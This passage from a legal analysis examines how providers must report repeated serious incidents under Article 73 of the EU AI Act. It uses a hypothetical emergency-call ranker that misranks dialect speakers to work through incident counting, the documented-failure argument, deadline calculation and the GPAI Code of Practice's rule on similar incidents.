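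McGregor and colleagues define a variant as an incident in its own right and give it its own identifier, which combines the original incident's number with a second number for the variant. Editors save work by reusing the analysis of the first case, but each later case can still be cited separately. This makes variants closer to bundling, in which several incidents share one report, than to the single-incident reading, which treats all the harms as one incident.

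The database's approach does not seem to have changed much since. In 2024, when it held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues still described variants as something it had "proposed", and wrote that the need for a quick way to cluster similar incidents was growing. The database's current editorial guide keeps the term "variant" but begins its definition with "a distinct incident", where the 2022 definition had only "an incident". The new wording is slightly closer to the separate-incident reading. But the guide also allows a single record to cover either a specific event or a "traceable episode", so editors can still treat some long-running cases as one incident.

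The editors made these choices to keep the catalogue useful, and the choices don't determine how Article 73 applies. The database has no filing deadlines, and an editor who wrongly groups two cases can correct the entry later, whereas a provider that makes the same mistake might leave an authority unaware of a death.

### When the incident ends

If one continuing malfunction is one incident, that incident must end at some point. Otherwise, a report filed in March could cover every death the same fault goes on to cause, however many years later.

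The most natural point for the incident to end is the repair, because the malfunctioning then stops. But then a provider that never repaired its system would never have to file a second report. The end date may also differ from place to place, for example if the Austrian call centre installs the update in May and the Bavarian one in July. If the provider retrains the ranker, closes its file in good faith and then learns that B has suffered harm in the same way, it is unclear whether B's case reopens the old incident or starts a new one.

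One could instead end the incident when the provider files its complete report under Article 73(5). Any later harm would then be a new incident, even if the fault was the same. This gives a definite date, but the provider chooses it. Article 73(5) sets no separate deadline for the complete report, so a provider could leave its report incomplete for months to add more patients to it. According to act legal, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, which partly addresses this problem, but Article 73 has no such rule.

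The end of the harm would be no easier to identify. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care because of the accusations. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording one event for the whole scandal and recording a separate incident for each family, but do not resolve it.

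The complete report is the most workable of these end points, provided that the Commission or an authority sets a date for it. A defender who accepted it would have to concede that any harm to B or C after that date is a new incident. The single-incident reading would then hardly apply to faults that outlast the provider's investigation.

### Patient C's death

The deadlines seem to count heavily against the reading, because a ten-day limit that started when the provider learned of A's case in March cannot sensibly apply to C's death in June. A defender has a fairly good answer, which is that a death can start a new ten-day limit for an incident already reported. Suppose that A dies in April of the injury the provider reported in March. Even a supporter of separate incidents would count one serious incident, because there was one call and one late ambulance. Either the ten-day limit ran out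 before A died, or the death started a new one. The second option is more sensible, and a defender can apply the same rule to C's death.

The comparison is imperfect because A's death worsens a harm already reported, whereas C is a new person whom the system harmed on another occasion. Article 73 also does not expressly restart the deadline in either case. But the example shows that a new deadline need not mean a new incident.

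A defender can give a similar answer about place. If C lives in Bavaria and the earlier patients live in Austria, the one continuing incident has now occurred in Germany too. The provider would then have to report to the German authority even though it had already reported to the Austrian one.

With both answers, the single-incident reading requires nearly as much after C's death as the separate-incident reading does. The two readings then differ mainly over patient B, who suffered the same kind of harm as A, in the same country and from the same fault. B's injury would neither shorten the time limit nor involve another authority, so under the single-incident reading the provider could leave it for an update with no fixed date, even though it may be the first sign that the repair has failed.

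## The view that a documented failure is not a malfunction

Under both the separate-incident and single-incident readings, the provider of the emergency-call system had something to report after patient A. Under the documented-failure reading, it may never have had anything to report, because the system made no more errors than the provider had documented. Nobody seems to have defended this view in public, but a provider could argue for it from the Commission's draft definitions.

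### How the argument works

The argument depends on the wording of two definitions in the European Commission's draft. Paragraph 8 defines an incident as a deviation in performance that was "not planned/programmed". Under paragraph 10, a malfunction occurs if a function does not perform as intended (the intended-function test) or if the system falls short of its stated performance (the stated-performance test).

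Suppose a provider states in the documentation that its system ranks 3% of stroke calls too low. The provider could argue that this error rate is itself a characteristic of the system's performance. A misranked call within the 3% would then not be a deviation, and so not an incident, and it would not breach the stated performance. The system would also be working as intended, because the provider set out to sell one that ranks 97% of stroke calls correctly.

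The Act gives this argument some support. In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 3* defines performance as a system's "ability" to achieve its intended purpose, and one error hardly proves that a system lacks an ability. *Article 9* requires providers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, not to zero. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A provider may therefore lawfully sell a system that it knows will misrank some calls, and it could argue that those errors should not count as malfunctions when they happen.

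### Three observed error rates

Suppose the system handles 10,000 stroke calls in a year. At the declared rate, it would rank 300 of them too low.

| Observed rate of stroke calls ranked too low | Intended-function test | Stated-performance test |
|---|---|---|
| 3% overall | Met by each misranked call, if the function is to rank each call correctly | Not met |
| 8% overall | Met in the same way | Met |
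| 3% overall, 20% in one dialect | Met in the same way | Depends on what the documentation states about the dialect |

At 3%, the provider has kept exactly to its declaration, so whether the system malfunctioned depends entirely on the intended-function test. If that test applies to each call separately, there were 300 malfunctions, although the provider would have to report only those that led to serious harm.

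At an 8% error rate, the system misranked 800 calls and fell short of its stated performance. But if 300 of those errors would have happened anyway, the provider cannot tell which 500 are extra. Each of the 800 errors has a 62.5% chance of being one of the extra 500. If an error led to serious harm, the shortfall therefore probably caused that harm, and a probable cause is enough for the Commission.

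The result would be different at an observed rate of 5%. Only 200 of the 500 errors would be extra, so the chance that a given error was extra would be 40%. A provider relying on the stated-performance test alone could admit that its system made two-thirds more errors than declared and still deny that the shortfall had probably harmed any particular patient. It could do so until the observed rate passed 6%, twice the declared rate.

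A rate is also hard to use when there are few cases. If a call centre has handled 100 stroke calls and the system misranked six, the true rate may have doubled to 6%, but a system with a true rate of 3% would misrank six or more about one time in twelve. The provider might need months of data to tell whether the rate has risen, but it has at most ten days to report a death. It can usually recognise a single badly ranked call much sooner.

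The dialect case shows that an average can hide a much higher error rate for one group. If 500 of the 10,000 calls are in the dialect, and the system misranks 100 of them (20%) and 200 of the other 9,500 (about 2.1%), the overall rate is still 3%.

Annex IV of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the technical documentation to state the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on which the provider intends it to be used. The system has failed the stated-performance test if the documentation gives 3% for dialect speakers too, but not if it gives 20% for them. If the documentation gives only the overall figure, the provider has literally kept to it, but has left out information that Annex IV seems to require. An authority would be right to read an unqualified 3% as a claim about every group of callers, because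 otherwise the provider would benefit from the omission.

### Whether a wrongly ranked call performs as intended

Paragraph 10 joins its two tests with "or", so a system that meets its stated performance can still malfunction. The emergency-call system's function is to put urgent calls first. When it puts a stroke call near the bottom of the queue, it has not performed that function as intended, whatever error rate the provider declared.

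The provider's best reply is that "function" means what the system does across all its calls, and that the provider intended a function with some errors. This confuses a prediction with an intention. An airline may expect to lose one suitcase in a thousand, and may publish that figure, but it does not intend to lose any. The reply also makes the intended-function test nearly the same as the other test, because a system would perform as intended whenever it kept to its declared error rate. The Commission would then have had no need to write both.

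A provider could respond that if every misranked call already fails the intended-function test, the stated-performance test might seem superfluous. But the stated-performance test is useful for systems whose outputs cannot be judged right or wrong one at a time. Suppose the ranker gave each caller a probability of stroke instead of a place in the queue. If a patient with a score of 10% turns out to have had a stroke, that does not prove the score wrong, since one in ten such patients should have had one. The fault would appear only if strokes were much more common among those patients than the scores implied. The documented-failure reading is most persuasive for systems of this kind, and much weaker for a ranker that puts a stroke call behind one about a sprained ankle.

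The Commission has taken a similar approach to another definition with two alternatives. Mondaq reports that its draft guidelines of May 2026 treat an AI system as a safety component if the provider intends it to fulfil a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A system that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently therefore qualifies if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its stated purpose is efficiency. By analogy, a provider's description of its error rate should not decide whether a call was misranked. This analogy is only moderately strong because the same guidelines treat the provider's stated purpose as the main test for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, which include emergency-call ranking.

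### Expected errors and planned ones

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act does not require a serious incident to be unexpected. The legislature could have excluded expected failures, as it did for certain documented side-effects in EU medical device law.

The provider's best answer is the word "planned" in paragraph 8, but planning an error is different from expecting one. The word may be there to exclude scheduled downtime. Paragraph 12 lists temporary downtime as an example of an incident or malfunction, but providers plan some downtime, such as an hour of maintenance on a Sunday night, and it would make sense not to treat that hour as an incident in itself. The provider did not plan to misrank patient A's call in the same way, even if it could have estimated how many calls it would misrank.

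Paragraph 12 also lists misclassifications without any condition about their frequency. It lists "significant drops in accuracy" separately, which would be odd if a misclassification counted only when accuracy had fallen below the declared level. Only one of the four examples, "unexpected system behaviour", is described as unexpected, which suggests that a malfunction doesn't have to be. These are short examples in an unfinished draft, though, and the Commission may not have been considering declared error rates when it wrote them.

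The OECD definition is even less helpful to the provider because it also covers harm from the "use" of an AI system, so a system that works exactly as its developer declared can still cause an AI incident. But Article 3(49) does not mention use, and a provider could argue that the legislature deliberately chose narrower words.

### The reward for declaring poor performance

Suppose two companies sell call rankers that each misrank 5% of stroke calls, but one declares an error rate of 3% and the other declares 10%. If a documented failure is not a malfunction, the second company would have no malfunctions to report while the first might have many, although their systems are equally dangerous. Companies would then have a reason to declare the highest error rate their customers would tolerate.

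The Act limits how high an error rate a company could declare. Article 15(3) requires it to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, where a buyer can compare it with a competitor's. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the level of accuracy against which the company has tested and validated the system and which users can expect. A company whose tests showed an error rate of 5% could not honestly declare 10%. If 10% were the true figure, the company would have to explain why that was appropriate for emergency calls and why the remaining risk was acceptable. Article 9 also requires it to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified, as far as technically feasible, through design and development.

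These limits answer part of the objection, but they depend heavily on the provider's judgement. Under Article 43(2), the provider of an emergency-call system checks its own compliance before release, without an outside assessor. Incident reports are one of the few ways an authority can find out that an error rate the provider thought acceptable is injuring people. If the declared rate determined which injuries the provider had to report, the authority would lose that evidence in the cases where the provider's judgement most needed checking.

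The provider has a better argument about volume. If one in ten of the 300 misranked calls ended in serious harm, it would have to file 30 reports a year for a system that performed exactly as declared. That is a reason for the Commission to let providers bundle reports or file periodic summary reports of the kind medical device law provides for, but not a good one for denying that the 30 patients were involved in serious incidents.

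### Failures foreseen before release and failures found afterwards

The documented-failure reading gets some of its appeal from the word "known", which can describe two different situations. In one, the provider tested the ranker on dialect speakers before release, found that it misranked 20% of their stroke calls, declared this and judged the risk acceptable. In the other, the provider learned of the problem only from patient A's case and had not corrected it when B and C called.

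Only the first situation fits the reading. There, the call centre could have read the figure before buying the system and told its staff to check dialect calls by hand. The provider could at least claim that A's injury fell within a risk it had assessed and disclosed. In the second situation, the provider had declared nothing about the dialect when A called. It knew the cause by the time B called, but knowing about a failure does not make the failure part of the system's stated performance.

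The provider might then add the dialect to its documentation. Suppose it reports A's case in March and in April raises the declared error rate for dialect speakers from 3% to 20%. It could argue that B, who calls in May, suffered harm from a documented failure. Paragraph 10 does not specify which version of the documentation counts, and the change may be proper because the Act requires providers to keep the documentation up to date.

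Updating the documentation should not change whether B's case is reportable. The system treats B's call the same way it treated A's, and it would be strange if the provider could end a malfunction by describing it more accurately. The better rule would compare the system with the performance declared when that version reached the market. Article 15 supports this rule because it requires systems to maintain consistent accuracy throughout their lifecycle. An accurate update warns deployers, but the provider must still correct a system that does not comply with the Act.

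The provider's earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable is not final in the first situation either. Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process, and the provider must use data from the system's operation to evaluate other risks that may arise. If the provider had assumed that dispatchers would catch nearly all the misranked dialect calls, C's death would be evidence against that assumption.

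### User errors that the provider knows about

Paragraph 14 of the draft excludes harm caused by users only if it results from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors". Harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse remains reportable. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

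A provider might try to bring the dialect within this exclusion by rewriting the intended purpose. Article 3(12) lets it specify the context and conditions of use, so it could state in the instructions that the system is not intended for callers who speak the dialect. This would probably not work for an emergency line, because the call centre cannot choose who calls and may not learn how a caller speaks until the system is already processing the call. Using the system for dialect speakers would then be very foreseeable misuse.

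Actual user error is a harder case. Suppose the system asks dispatchers to enter the caller's age and fills in 30 by default. On a busy night, a dispatcher leaves the default in place for a man of 80, the system ranks his call too low, and he suffers serious harm. Even if the provider did not expect this error, the test in Article 3(13) is whether the behaviour was reasonably foreseeable, and it is easy to foresee that a hurried dispatcher will skip a field.

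If the same error occurs at three more call centres and the provider hears about each case, the error is no longer unexpected in any ordinary sense. A warning in the instructions would only show that the provider foresaw it. Later cases therefore fall outside the exclusion because the provider knows about the error, whereas on the documented-failure reading that knowledge removes the duty to report.

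The provider's one remaining argument would be that the ranker worked correctly on the age it received. Medical device law expressly includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" in its definition of an incident, and the AI Act does not. However, paragraph 10 applies the stated performance to reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as to the intended purpose, and Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people. A ranker that treats an 80-year-old as 30 without warning whenever a dispatcher is in a hurry arguably fails on both counts. After several such cases, the provider would be unwise to rely on paragraph 14 as a reason not to report the next one.

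## When the deadline starts if the cause is already known

On the separate-incident reading, A, B and C each need a report with its own deadline. The outer limit starts when the provider becomes aware of the case, but the report is due at once when the provider establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one (the causal trigger). A provider that already knows why its system fails will usually reach the causal trigger sooner, so in practice it has less time to report a recurrence than it had for the first case.

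Suppose all three patients live in Austria. The provider learns of A's injury on 5 January 2028 and finds the cause on 25 January. It has not yet repaired the system when it learns of B's injury on 9 February and of C's death on 3 March.

### The outer limit is not an allowance

The 15-day limit in Article 73(2) of the EU AI Act applies "in any event", so the report is due when the provider establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, or when the 15 days end, whichever comes first.

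Suppose that on Monday 10 January the provider's engineers open the record of Patient A's call and see that the system ranked it behind a call about a sprained wrist, but do not know why. The relevant link is between "the AI system and the serious incident", so the provider does not need to trace the incident to the dialect. A low ranking followed by a long wait makes a link to the system reasonably likely. The report is therefore due on 10 or 11 January, although the outer limit is 20 January. If the provider waited until it understood the cause on 25 January, it would miss the outer limit by five days. It should send an incomplete report first and add the cause later.

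Paragraph 2 also requires the reporting period to take account of the incident's severity. This sentence may only introduce the shorter limits in the next two paragraphs, but it fits badly with the idea that a provider can always wait 15 days to report that its system left someone partly paralysed.

Paragraph 4, on deaths, has the same structure, except that suspicion of a causal link is enough. The wording of paragraph 3, on critical infrastructure and widespread infringements, does not make the deadline depend on a causal link. The report is due "immediately, and not later than two days after" awareness, so knowing the cause in advance does not change the date.

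In paragraph 38 of its draft guidance, the European Commission restates the 15-day rule without the causal trigger. It says the provider must report immediately but no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident. Read literally, this would make A's report due on about 5 January, before anyone had looked at the call record. A less careful reader might instead treat the 15 days as the real deadline, because the Commission doesn't specify there which event "immediately" follows. The omission is probably loose summarising, since the Commission cites Article 73(2) in paragraph 13 for the requirement that a malfunction be causal or likely to be causal. It matters little for B and C, because awareness and the causal trigger are at most a day or so apart.

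Medical device law has similar limits of 15, 10 and 2 days, but it can give manufacturers more time for dangers they foresaw. The 10-day limit covers deaths and "unanticipated" serious deteriorations in health, while anticipated ones fall under the 15-day limit. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) treats a deterioration as anticipated if the manufacturer considered it in its risk analysis and documented it. Article 73 has no such distinction, so a provider that knew about the dialect before B called gets no extra days.

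The Medical Device Coordination Group consists of representatives of all the Member States. Its guidance is not binding even for medical devices, and it does not apply to the AI Act. It is still useful because the two laws share much of the same wording, and the Commission acknowledges in its draft that a later revision of the document inspired its own list of serious harms to health. QbD Group's *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released* describes the changes in that January 2025 revision as minor clarifications to the previous one.

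### What the fault can do and what it did

Once the provider has found the fault, it knows that its system can rank a stroke call in the dialect too low and that a patient can suffer harm as a result. It does not yet know whether this happened to B. Product liability lawyers call the first general causation and the second specific causation. For example, a drug may be able to damage the liver without having damaged that of a particular patient who also drinks heavily.

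Article 73(2) concerns specific causation, because the causal link has to be between the AI system and "the serious incident". For B, the provider has to find out whether the system ranked the call too low, whether that delayed the ambulance, and whether B would have been better off without the delay.

Knowing the cause helps mostly with the ranking. In January the engineers might have spent days considering a bad line or an unusual choice of words. In February they know what to listen for, and they can play B's recording through a copy of the ranker in an hour or two. (A copy leaves the live system unaltered, so they need not inform the authority first.)

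Already knowing the fault helps much less in establishing whether it caused the harm. Suppose B called during a storm, when every ambulance in the district was already out. B waited 50 minutes and would have waited just as long at the top of the queue. The known fault occurred again, but it did not harm B, so there is no serious incident to report.

Under the Commission's test, the malfunction must have caused the harm "in its concrete form", so the result can depend on how specifically the harm is described. Suppose doctors estimate that a prompt ambulance would have given B a 40% chance of full recovery and otherwise, most likely, a milder impairment. The test is not met if the harm is "a lasting impairment", because B would probably have suffered one anyway, but it is met if the harm is the impairment B actually has, which B would probably have escaped. The Commission's wording favours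 the second description.

The same wording makes it hard to argue that C would have died anyway. Even if a prompt ambulance would have given C only one more day, it would have prevented the death in its concrete form, on that day. This result is rather broad, and the Commission may not have had such cases in mind.

A provider does not have to finish this analysis before it reports. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough for an injury, and a suspicion of one is enough for a death. For injuries, medical device law requires a "reasonably possible" relationship, which the Medical Device Coordination Group takes to mean that the manufacturer cannot reasonably exclude the device as a contributory cause. "Likelihood" suggests a slightly higher threshold. But the kinds of evidence are presumably the same under both laws, and the group tells manufacturers to consider previous similar serious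 incidents, among other factors. On that approach, A's case is a reason to suspect the system in B's.

Whether the dialect or some other defect was responsible this time is irrelevant to the causal trigger, because the system misranked B's call either way. The provider therefore doesn't need to identify the defect before reporting B's case, although the question matters a great deal to anyone who counts one incident per malfunction.

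### The dates for A, B and C

| Patient | Provider learns of the case | Causal trigger, probably | Outer limit | On the single-incident reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 January | 10 January | 20 January | The same |
| B | 9 February | 10 February | 24 February | An update, with no fixed date |
| C | 3 March | 3 March | 13 March | An update, by 13 March if a death starts a new limit |

The trigger date for B is based on the assumption that the call centre's notice describes the wait and the injury, and that the engineers check the recording the next day. Once they hear the dialect and see the low rank, they can hardly deny that a link is reasonably likely. They may still lack the hospital's records, but the Medical Device Coordination Group does not accept that as a reason for delay. It expects an initial report followed by a fuller one.

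For C, the provider only has to suspect a connection. On 3 March it hears that a stroke patient who spoke the dialect died after a long wait, and it has known since January that its system misjudges such calls. A provider that did not know about the fault might need a few days to suspect a connection, but this one would have to explain why it did not suspect its system the same day.

It is less certain how soon the provider must then report to do so "immediately". The Medical Device Coordination Group reads the word as without any delay that the manufacturer causes intentionally or negligently. The Commission gives a figure of 24 hours for deployers but none for providers reporting a serious incident. A report on B by Friday 11 February would satisfy either standard. A report sent on 24 February would be within the outer limit but two weeks late, unless the provider could justify the delay.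 C's case is harder because 3 March 2028 is a Friday. An authority might tolerate a report on Monday morning, but a company whose product handles emergency calls at weekends would have difficulty justifying the delay on the grounds that its own staff were off.

Article 73 has no rule on how to count the days. A 1971 Council regulation on periods, dates and time limits therefore applies, as it does to EU legislation generally, and the Medical Device Coordination Group uses it for device reports. The day the manufacturer becomes aware is day zero, and the period starts at the start of the next day. Weekends and public holidays count, so 6 January, a public holiday in Austria, is day one for A. The period ends at midnight on the last day, or on the next working day if the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday.

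None of the three outer limits has to be moved, because 20 January and 24 February are Thursdays, 13 March is a Monday, and none is a public holiday in Austria. If the provider had learned of C's death on 1 or 2 March, the tenth day would have been a Saturday or a Sunday, and the limit would have moved to Monday, 13 March.

The 1971 regulation also provides that any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. This could double the shortest limit in Article 73, from two days to four. If a provider learns on Friday 3 March that its system has irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the limit would run to Tuesday 7 March instead of Sunday 5 March. The duty to report immediately would still apply over the weekend.

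On the single-incident reading, only A's dates are certain. B's case could wait for an update, and C's date depends on whether a death can start a new ten-day limit within an existing incident. An example in the medical device guidance gives some support to the idea that it can. A manufacturer learns on 1 July 2022 that a complaint concerns a serious incident, so its report is due by 16 July. On 2 July it learns that the patient has died, which moves the due date to 12 July. The death has its own limit, although there is still only one incident. However, the manufacturer in the example has not yet filed a report, and the death is that of the patient it already knew about, whereas C is a new case.

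### Whose knowledge starts the outer limit

Being aware of a serious incident must mean knowing about the event and the harm, even if the cause is not yet established. A provider could argue that the 15 days start only once it knows that its system caused the harm, because a serious incident is defined as one in which a system has led to harm. But the report is already due immediately at that point, so the 15-day limit would never matter. The Medical Device Coordination Group likewise counts from the day the manufacturer first receives information about a potentially serious incident, not from the end of its investigation.

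A provider may still be unsure of the cause on day 15. For medical devices, Article 87(7) of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) expressly requires a manufacturer that is uncertain whether an incident is reportable to report it anyway, and the standard form lets it close the case later as non-reportable. Article 73 of the AI Act has no such rule, but its words "in any event" suggest that an AI provider may not stay silent while it is unsure. The difference should rarely matter for a recurrence, since a provider that already knows the fault has few honest reasons to be unsure for 15 days.

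It is harder to determine whose awareness counts. The limit starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If this means that the call centre's knowledge starts the provider's limit, the provider could miss the deadline before it knew of the incident. For example, if the call centre learned of C's death on 21 February but told the provider only on 3 March, the ten days would have run out on 2 March.

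The better interpretation is that "where applicable" refers to a deployer that has to report in the provider's place. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase for the deployer that submits an incomplete report, and there it can only mean a deployer that is reporting. A deployer has to report when it cannot reach the provider, which the European Commission would assume after 24 hours without an answer. Paragraph 38 of the Commission's draft also supports this interpretation, because it mentions only the provider's awareness.

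The texts are not consistent, though, about whose knowledge or suspicion starts the deadline. In paragraph 22, the Commission counts the two-day limit from the awareness of the "provider/deployer". Article 73(4) makes the report on a death due once "the provider or the deployer" suspects a causal relationship, and omits the words "where applicable". If Article 73(4) is taken literally, a dispatcher's suspicion about C would make the provider's report due.

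These differences shrink to about a day if the call centre notifies the provider within 24 hours, as described in paragraph 47 of the draft. A careful provider would ask when the call centre found out and count from then. If the call centre found out about B on 8 February, the provider would treat 23 February as the latest date for reporting it.

The 24-hour notice also depends on how one counts incidents. The call centre must give this notice once it has identified a serious incident. If B is part of an incident that the call centre has already reported, the duty arguably does not arise again, and the provider might never hear about B from the call centre.

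The Medical Device Coordination Group treats a provider as aware as soon as any employee or representative receives the information, including the staff of a subcontractor that handles complaints. If a support desk in Lisbon receives the notice about B on 9 February and forwards it to the provider's lawyers on 21 February, the outer limit is still 24 February. Article 73 does not require this rule, but if the deadline ran only from when the legal department was told, a company could extend it by being badly organised.

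Such delays are quite likely when the cause is known, because software engineers routinely close a new bug report as a duplicate if it describes a fault they are already working on. An engineer might read about B on 9 February, recognise the dialect problem and close the ticket, as they would for a slow-loading web page. But under Article 73, the provider would have become aware of B's injury that day, and the closed ticket would later be evidence of exactly when.

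### Recurrences the provider expects

From 25 January, the provider knows that its system will misrank more dialect callers until it repairs the fault, and that some of them may suffer serious harm. But a provider can be aware of a serious incident only after it has happened, so this knowledge is not yet awareness of B's case. If it were, the 15 days for B would have started on 25 January and ended on 9 February, the day the provider heard of B.

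Neither Article 73 nor the draft treats a provider as aware of what it should have known, so it might seem safer not to look. A provider that never asks what happened to its dialect callers will learn of fewer injuries, and learn of them later, than one that checks every week.

Article 72 restricts this tactic. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the provider's monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. The duty has to be proportionate to the risks, and after patient A's case the risk to dialect callers is obvious. A provider that stops looking at those calls would breach Article 72. But that breach does not itself start the 15-day deadline. To prove that a report was late, an authority would still have to show when someone at the company received the information.

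An authority could show this more easily if it followed the medical device guidance, which counts from when the information is received, not from when someone understands it. An unopened email about B would then start the time limit, but a report that the provider never requested from the call centre would not.

Automated monitoring falls between the two. Suppose the provider has programmed an alert for stroke calls in the dialect that end in a hospital admission, and the alert for B appears on a dashboard on 1 February, eight days before anyone opens it. The provider set up the alert to inform its staff of such cases, so it would be reasonable to treat it like an unopened email, even though no employee has literally received anything. The outer limit would then move to 16 February. Raw call logs that nobody has analysed are different, since they may contain evidence of a misranking, but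 nobody has been notified that a patient suffered harm.

A provider may also learn of the misranking first and the harm later. Suppose it hears on 9 February only that B waited 50 minutes, and learns of B's lasting impairment from a hospital letter on 1 March. Under medical device law, it could already have to report after the first message, because an incident that might have led to serious harm is enough. The AI Act requires a report only for actual harm, so the provider may not have had to report anything on 9 February.

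Under a Medical Device Coordination Group rule, if a manufacturer first judges an incident not to be serious and then receives information that changes the assessment, the reporting period starts when it receives that information. In B's case, the deadline would then be 16 March at the latest. The group describes these cases as exceptional, and a provider with a known fault should not rely on the rule too readily. On 9 February, the provider in B's case knew that its system had probably delayed help for a stroke patient, and it could have phoned the call centre to ask how B was.

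### Whether the same link can be established twice

One could argue from the Act's wording that none of this applies to a recurrence. The report is due immediately after the provider "has established a causal link", and a provider can establish a fact only once. The provider established in January that its system delays help for dialect callers and so harms them. On this reading, it establishes nothing new when it hears of B, so it has no new duty to report.

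The argument relies on confusing general causation with specific causation. In January the provider established that its system had harmed A, and a little later it established why. It could not yet have established a link with B's injury, which had not happened. The engineers first established that the system had probably harmed B when they checked B's recording on 10 February.

Even if the argument were sound, it would remove only the causal trigger. The outer limit depends on awareness and applies "in any event", so the provider would still have to report B by 24 February and C by 13 March. The provider would get two more weeks to report B because it already knew its system was dangerous. The argument also could not apply to a second power cut caused by a known fault, because paragraph 3 has no causal trigger.

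One could also argue that if the link was established before B called, the provider has nothing left to establish and must report B's case as soon as it becomes aware of the injury. The deadline would then be 9 February instead of 10 February. This reading is a little too strict, because the provider should have time to check that B spoke the dialect and that the system ranked the call too low, but it is closer to the purpose of the rule than an exemption would be.

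The argument about establishing a link twice works only if A, B and C are a single serious incident, because the provider has then already established a link with "the serious incident". But if they are a single incident, the provider has no duty to file a new report on B anyway, so the argument adds nothing.

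## What the general-purpose AI Code of Practice says about similar incidents

Measure 9.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, ends with a sentence that lets a company add later "similar" incidents to its reports on the first one. Article 73 has no sentence on repeated incidents.

The European Commission appointed the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs as independent experts. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote it for the developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

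Suppose the ranker in the emergency-call example runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, another company developed the model and signed the Code, and the dialect fault lies in the model. The ranker's provider must still report under Article 73. The model's provider has a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Commitment 9 of the Code sets out one way to fulfil it.

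### What the model's provider reports, and when

Under Measure 9.3, the time limit for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | Limit for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
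| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These limits resemble those in Article 73, but they start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement rather than of the incident itself. A model developer might read about patient A in a newspaper without knowing that its model was part of the ranker. If the ranker's provider tells the developer about the model's involvement on 25 January 2028, the day the engineers find the cause, the initial report is due by 9 February, unless there are exceptional circumstances. For a recurrence, the difference mostly disappears, because a developer that knows about the ranker and the dialect will suspect its model as soon as it hears of B.

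The five-day limit applies to cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list. It is safer to report a breach even if it does not lead to a listed harm, such as serious harm to property. One could argue that such a breach is not a serious incident, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. But theft of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) might then go unreported, even though Measure 9.3 names it. Signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

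The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Article 73 does not set a schedule for updates or a final report.

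### Several incidents in one set of reports

If "multiple similar serious incidents" occur within the reporting timelines, the Code allows the provider to include them in "the report(s) of the first serious incident". The plural "incidents" and the word "first" imply that the drafters regarded them as separate incidents. The permission to combine them implies the same, since it would be unnecessary for a single incident. In the example, B and C would be the second and third incidents, even if the provider described them in its reports on A.

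Harms from the same fault are the most obvious example of similar incidents, so it would be odd if the sentence left them out. On the single-incident reading, however, the sentence could cover only incidents that resemble each other but have different causes, and a continuing fault would remain one incident. Measure 9.2 gives this some support because it calls for the incident's start and end dates and allows the victim to be an "affected group". But an incident can also have start and end dates because it lasts for some time, as a power cut does.

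The glossary defines a "similar model" but not a similar incident. The test that McGregor and colleagues proposed for variants would be a sensible guide, although "similar" is looser and does not require the same cause. This looseness is useful because the initial report does not have to include a root cause analysis, so a provider may have to decide whether to combine two cases before it knows why either happened.

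The provider may be able to combine A and B even if it retrained the model between them. The glossary says that there may be many versions of the same model and that which ones a rule covers depends on the context. The report should still name the version.

Combining reports can save a lot of paperwork. Suppose three similar incidents happen in the same week and the repair takes 25 weeks. If the provider reported them separately, each would need an initial report, six updates and a final report, or 24 documents in total. Combining the reports would reduce that to eight.

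### Two meanings of "within the reporting timelines"

The phrase could refer only to the time allowed for the initial report, or to the whole period until the final report. To compare the two readings, suppose B calls on 1 February, the model's provider sends its initial report on A on 9 February, C dies on 2 March, and the provider sends an update on 8 March. The provider retrains the model on 1 April, which resolves the incident, so the final report is due by 31 May. Two more patients, D and E, then suffer serious harm to their health because the retraining has not worked.

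| Recurrence | Provider learns of it | Its own limit | If only the initial period counts | If the whole period counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, injury on 1 February | 9 February | 24 February | May join A's reports | May join A's reports |
| C, death on 2 March | 3 March | 13 March | Needs its own report | May join A's reports |
| D, injury on 10 May | 10 May | 25 May | Needs its own report | May join A's final report |
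| E, injury on 1 July | 1 July | 16 July | Needs its own report | Needs its own report |

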